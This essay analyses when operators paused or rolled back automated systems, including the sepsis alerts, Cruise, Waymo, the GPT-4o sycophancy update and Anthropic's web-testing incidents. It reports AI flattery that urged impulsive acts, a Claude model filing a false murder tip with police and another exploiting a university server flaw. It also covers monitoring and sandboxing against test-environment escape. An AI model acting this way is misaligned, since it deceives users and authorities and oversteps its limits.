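The Epic Sepsis Model is part of a records system that many US hospitals use. It scores patients for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when a score passes a threshold. In April 2020 the University of Michigan hospital's committee on clinical AI paused the alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, this was three to four weeks after the university's first COVID-19 admission. COVID-19 causes fever, as sepsis often does, so fever had become a less reliable sign of sepsis.

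A study of 24 U.S. hospitals found that daily alerts rose by 43% after the first COVID-19 patients arrived. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Alerts increased even though the hospitals had cancelled planned operations and so had fewer patients, as Piatek notes in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

A count of alerts can't show how many were false. More than a quarter of hospital patients in the first COVID-19 wave needed intensive care or died, so some of the extra alerts may have been right. The hospital didn't need to know how many were right before acting, because overstretched nurses will start to ignore alerts that come too often, even accurate ones.

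Nurses can tell when alarms go off too often, but the model also had an older fault that they were in no position to notice: it failed to raise alarms for many patients with sepsis. Researchers at the university later tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. It had produced alerts for 18% of the patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis. The researchers published this result in June 2021, more than a year after the pause.

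Epic has since revised the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, much better than guessing, but accuracy varied between institutions and most alerts were still false. The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients. If Michigan had done so before using the model, it could have discovered the missed cases without a pandemic.

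### A collision that Cruise's software misread

California restricted Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, before suspending it. In August 2023, after a Cruise car hit a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) halved the company's permitted San Francisco fleet of 300 driverless cars, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023).

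On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. A technical review for Cruise found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and the car was programmed to pull over after side impacts.

That was a hidden failure in the strict sense because ordinary driving would never show how the car responded to a person trapped underneath. Every car ran the same software, so halving the fleet had halved the number of chances for the fault to appear without making any car safer.

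The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. At least part of the delay came from a dispute over how much of a video Cruise had shown the agency. The DMV said Cruise at first showed it only the collision and the initial stop. It said it learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full recording on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown officials the whole video. KQED reported that the DMV cited both safety and Cruise's failure to disclose full details as reasons for the suspension.

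California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no time limit on the suspension of Cruise's driverless permits. CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis* reported that the company could still test cars with a safety driver aboard. Within days Cruise stopped driverless operation across the country, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless service in California.

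A regulator that thinks it has seen an incomplete recording of a crash has less reason to trust the company's account of everything else. Cruise could fairly argue that a human driver had caused the original crash and that one rare collision was weak evidence about its cars' overall safety, but that argument would do little to restore the regulator's trust.

### Good scores and uneasy testers

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company acknowledges that this behaviour raises concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

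The update scored well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they described a change in tone rather than flattery. None of the company's tests before release measured flattery directly. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update despite the testers' concerns, which it later called the wrong decision.

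The trial numbers were much weaker evidence than they looked. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Flattery will also tend to score well in a trial that measures whether users like the result, because people often enjoy it.

Suppose that 5% of updates are harmfully flattering, and that users in trials prefer 80% of sound updates and 90% of flattering ones. After a good trial, the chance that an update is flattering is 5.6%, slightly above the original 5%. Suppose also that testers feel uneasy about 10% of sound updates and 50% of flattering ones, independently of the trial result. If an update does well in the trial but makes testers uneasy, the chance that it is flattering rises to about 23%. In this example, the testers' unease is far more informative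 than the trial result, even though most of the updates that bother them are sound.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began returning users to the earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. At that scale, even a three-day fault can matter. If half of them used the update and one in 100,000 of those users acted on harmful advice from it, that would be 2,500 people.

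OpenAI then said that testers' judgement alone could block a launch over problems of personality, deception or reliability, even when the scores were good. It planned tests for flattery, more hands-on checking and an optional trial phase for users willing to give feedback. It also promised to announce small updates, after releasing this one with little notice. Willison (2025), who had found the company's first explanation thin, compared the longer account to a good engineering report on a service outage.

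OpenAI still relies on scores, but it now describes their limits more openly. Its *How we measure alignment* combines fixed tests with observation of real use and with AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. It also reports that models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so awareness of a test doesn't always make a model look better than it is. Models with better scores still tended to behave better in use. The scores therefore seem useful for comparing versions on known faults, but they would not have helped in April 2025, because nobody was scoring flattery then.

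### School buses in Austin

In September 2025 a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October. School Transportation News reported that the agency thought similar incidents had likely happened before, despite the lack of other reports, because Waymo's cars were covering about 2 million miles a week.

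School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that record passing vehicles, and by early December the school district had counted 20 illegal passes by Waymo cars that school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. Waymo had identified a software fault that let a car slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. It updated the software on 17 November and said that its cars now handled such situations better than human drivers. But the district reported five more passes in November after Waymo said it had updated its software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company then agreed to a formal recall.

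The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo kept driving there. The fault was visible, and a correction was easy to check. There had been 20 passes in about 15 school weeks, or 1.3 a week, so if a software change made no difference, there would be only a 2% chance of three school weeks without an incident. Waymo could have stayed away from schools at those hours, tested the change with staff and buses, and then returned gradually.

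Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses in 2026. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. Six vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped, and none crashed. Another incident occurred on 14 January. School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student* describes cars still passing buses after several attempts to correct the problem. It also reports that NHTSA opened a separate investigation on 28 January after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California.

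The NTSB's March 2026 findings were preliminary, although School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), suggests the matter was settled. The remote worker's mistake explains only one of more than 20 incidents. It also points to a weakness in the system's design, if one wrong answer from a remote worker can send a car past a stopped bus. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January 2026, so early 2027 at the soonest. The NTSB's case page still gave no final finding in September 2026.

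Waymo suspends service when the problem is obvious. It did so temporarily in December 2025, when its cars blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The company can keep operating when its cars pass school buses because this usually does no damage, whereas a car blocking a street immediately inconveniences everyone behind it. Yet the possible harm from passing a school bus is much worse.

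### Claude on live websites

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police website's spam filter caught the tip. The model's instructions forbade logging in or sharing personal information but not submitting forms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text and did not mean to deceive anyone.

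Anthropic found the false murder tip its model had sent to Philadelphia police on 28 September, after 72 days, and stopped the automated test that had produced it. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the company told the police on 7 October and published a report on this and other incidents two days later. In another incident, a model exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation. Some of the affected sites belonged to US government agencies. The police called the delay unacceptable and said that companies must prevent their systems from giving false information to law enforcement, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

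Anthropic had already been looking for problems. After more serious incidents that summer, it paused work in some training environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes, the closed environments meant to keep a model away from outside systems. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before going back, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

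Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new automatic monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment or use unexpected internet access. The company also ran monitors over transcripts of recent tests of unreleased models. These were sensible checks for a model that breaks out, but the model that wrote to the police was allowed to use the web and did something there that nobody had thought to forbid.

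In October Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". This condition is better than a fixed end date, but "reliably" needs a number, which a blind trial with planted misbehaviour could provide.

The cutoff may have made Anthropic's tests safer for other people's websites but somewhat less informative about its models. Tests on imitation websites are less realistic, and OpenAI notes that more capable models get better at spotting inconsistencies in synthetic data.

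### A training delay without an incident

When Amodei outlined his proposed laws on 30 November 2026, he also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision. The company wanted to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. It also held back new frontier models from general release until its filters against misuse improved.

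Amodei called six weeks substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies the pace of AI development, responded to the announcement by estimating that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

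Both assessments can be right, because a company's lead over its rivals is not the same as the date when anyone first builds a dangerous system. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay, and its competitors did not have to stop, which probably explains much of the difference. At that rate, Anthropic has to delay training by about two to three weeks for each day of postponement.

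Lifland considers the announcement a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. His group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. The two men disagree most about how long it will take to learn to build very capable AI safely. Lifland does not think a year or two will be enough.

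Even a delay of a few days could be worthwhile if Anthropic used the six weeks to fix weaknesses that would otherwise have gone into the next model. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it did. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share filing of 26 October, so the decision was not new. The blog accepts that some part of the schedule did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

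In a similar decision earlier in 2026, OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, according to Rodriguez (2026) in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. Safety testers then told the company they could not determine whether Astra was safe, partly because it recognised about half of the tests, but OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez blames competition, since each week of waiting gives rivals a chance to take customers and researchers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

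### Hidden faults and visible triggers

None of the six decisions was a response to a fault that people had watched grow, as they might watch a crack in a weld. The sepsis model's failure to detect most cases came closest to being slow and hidden, but it was not what led the hospital to act. Cruise's fault was hidden but not slow, because it was fully present from the day the software was installed in the cars. The false police tip took seconds to send, and the record of it then sat among the test transcripts for ten weeks. Anyone present could see the flattery and the illegal passes of school buses.

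In four cases, the operator or regulator acted after visible problems. The evidence came from nurses, a pedestrian's serious injury, ChatGPT users and a school district, and could not easily be put down to chance. Anthropic cut off internet access after an internal review, and only the training delay did not follow an incident. This section probably undercounts actions prompted by internal findings, because a company that drops a bad update before release may never mention it.

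The severity of the harm doesn't explain how quickly people acted. OpenAI began its rollback three days after release, though nobody had shown that a user had come to serious harm. California's DMV took 22 days to suspend Cruise after a severe injury. OpenAI was faster partly because it had its own data and needed nobody's permission, while the DMV had to get a recording from the company it was investigating.

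In the other cases, it mattered at least as much who had the records. The Austin district could challenge Waymo's account because its own buses had cameras. The Philadelphia police had received the false tip but could not know that an AI model had written it, so they depended on Anthropic to find out and tell them.

### When there is a good version to go back to

OpenAI could act quickly because the fault came with an update and the previous version was still available. Waymo and Cruise had no earlier version known to handle the situation correctly, so they could not rely on a rollback. Their quick options were to restrict where and when the cars drove, or to stop them.

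Easy rollback may also make a company more willing to release a system it has doubts about. If OpenAI had expected that undoing the update would require a month's outage, it would probably have taken the testers' unease more seriously. Releasing first and reversing later is reasonable when users will notice a fault within days and it will do little harm in the meantime, but it is a bad plan for hidden faults because nobody will know a rollback is needed.

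### What stopping costs the people who rely on a system

At Michigan, a pause could hurt patients whose sepsis the staff had not yet recognised. In the 2018–19 records, the model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, about 7% of all those with sepsis. It produced alerts for 6,971 patients in total, or 38 for each of those 183. Switching it off was probably right when wards were full of COVID-19 patients and nurses were already overloaded, but it meant losing alerts that could have helped some patients. A hospital with a more accurate model, or with fewer staff watching for sepsis in other ways, could reasonably decide to keep its model on.

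Suspending Waymo's entire fleet would have sent many passengers back to human drivers. If the cars crash less often than people do, as the company maintains, this could have caused more injuries than it prevented. That is a good argument against a full suspension over the school bus problem, but it hardly applies to keeping the cars off a few streets for a few hours on school days.

Anthropic's cutoff and training delay let existing customers keep using the models they already had. Withdrawing a model that people have used for a long time is harder. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and so many users objected that it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had become attached to it, perhaps partly because of the same agreeable manner that had become excessive in April. Their distress at losing the model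 was a harm, even though their attachment is weak evidence that it was good for them.

OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its count only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, though that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. The company gave about two weeks' notice, which left people who depended on the model every day little time to adjust but would be far too long to keep running a model that was giving dangerous advice.
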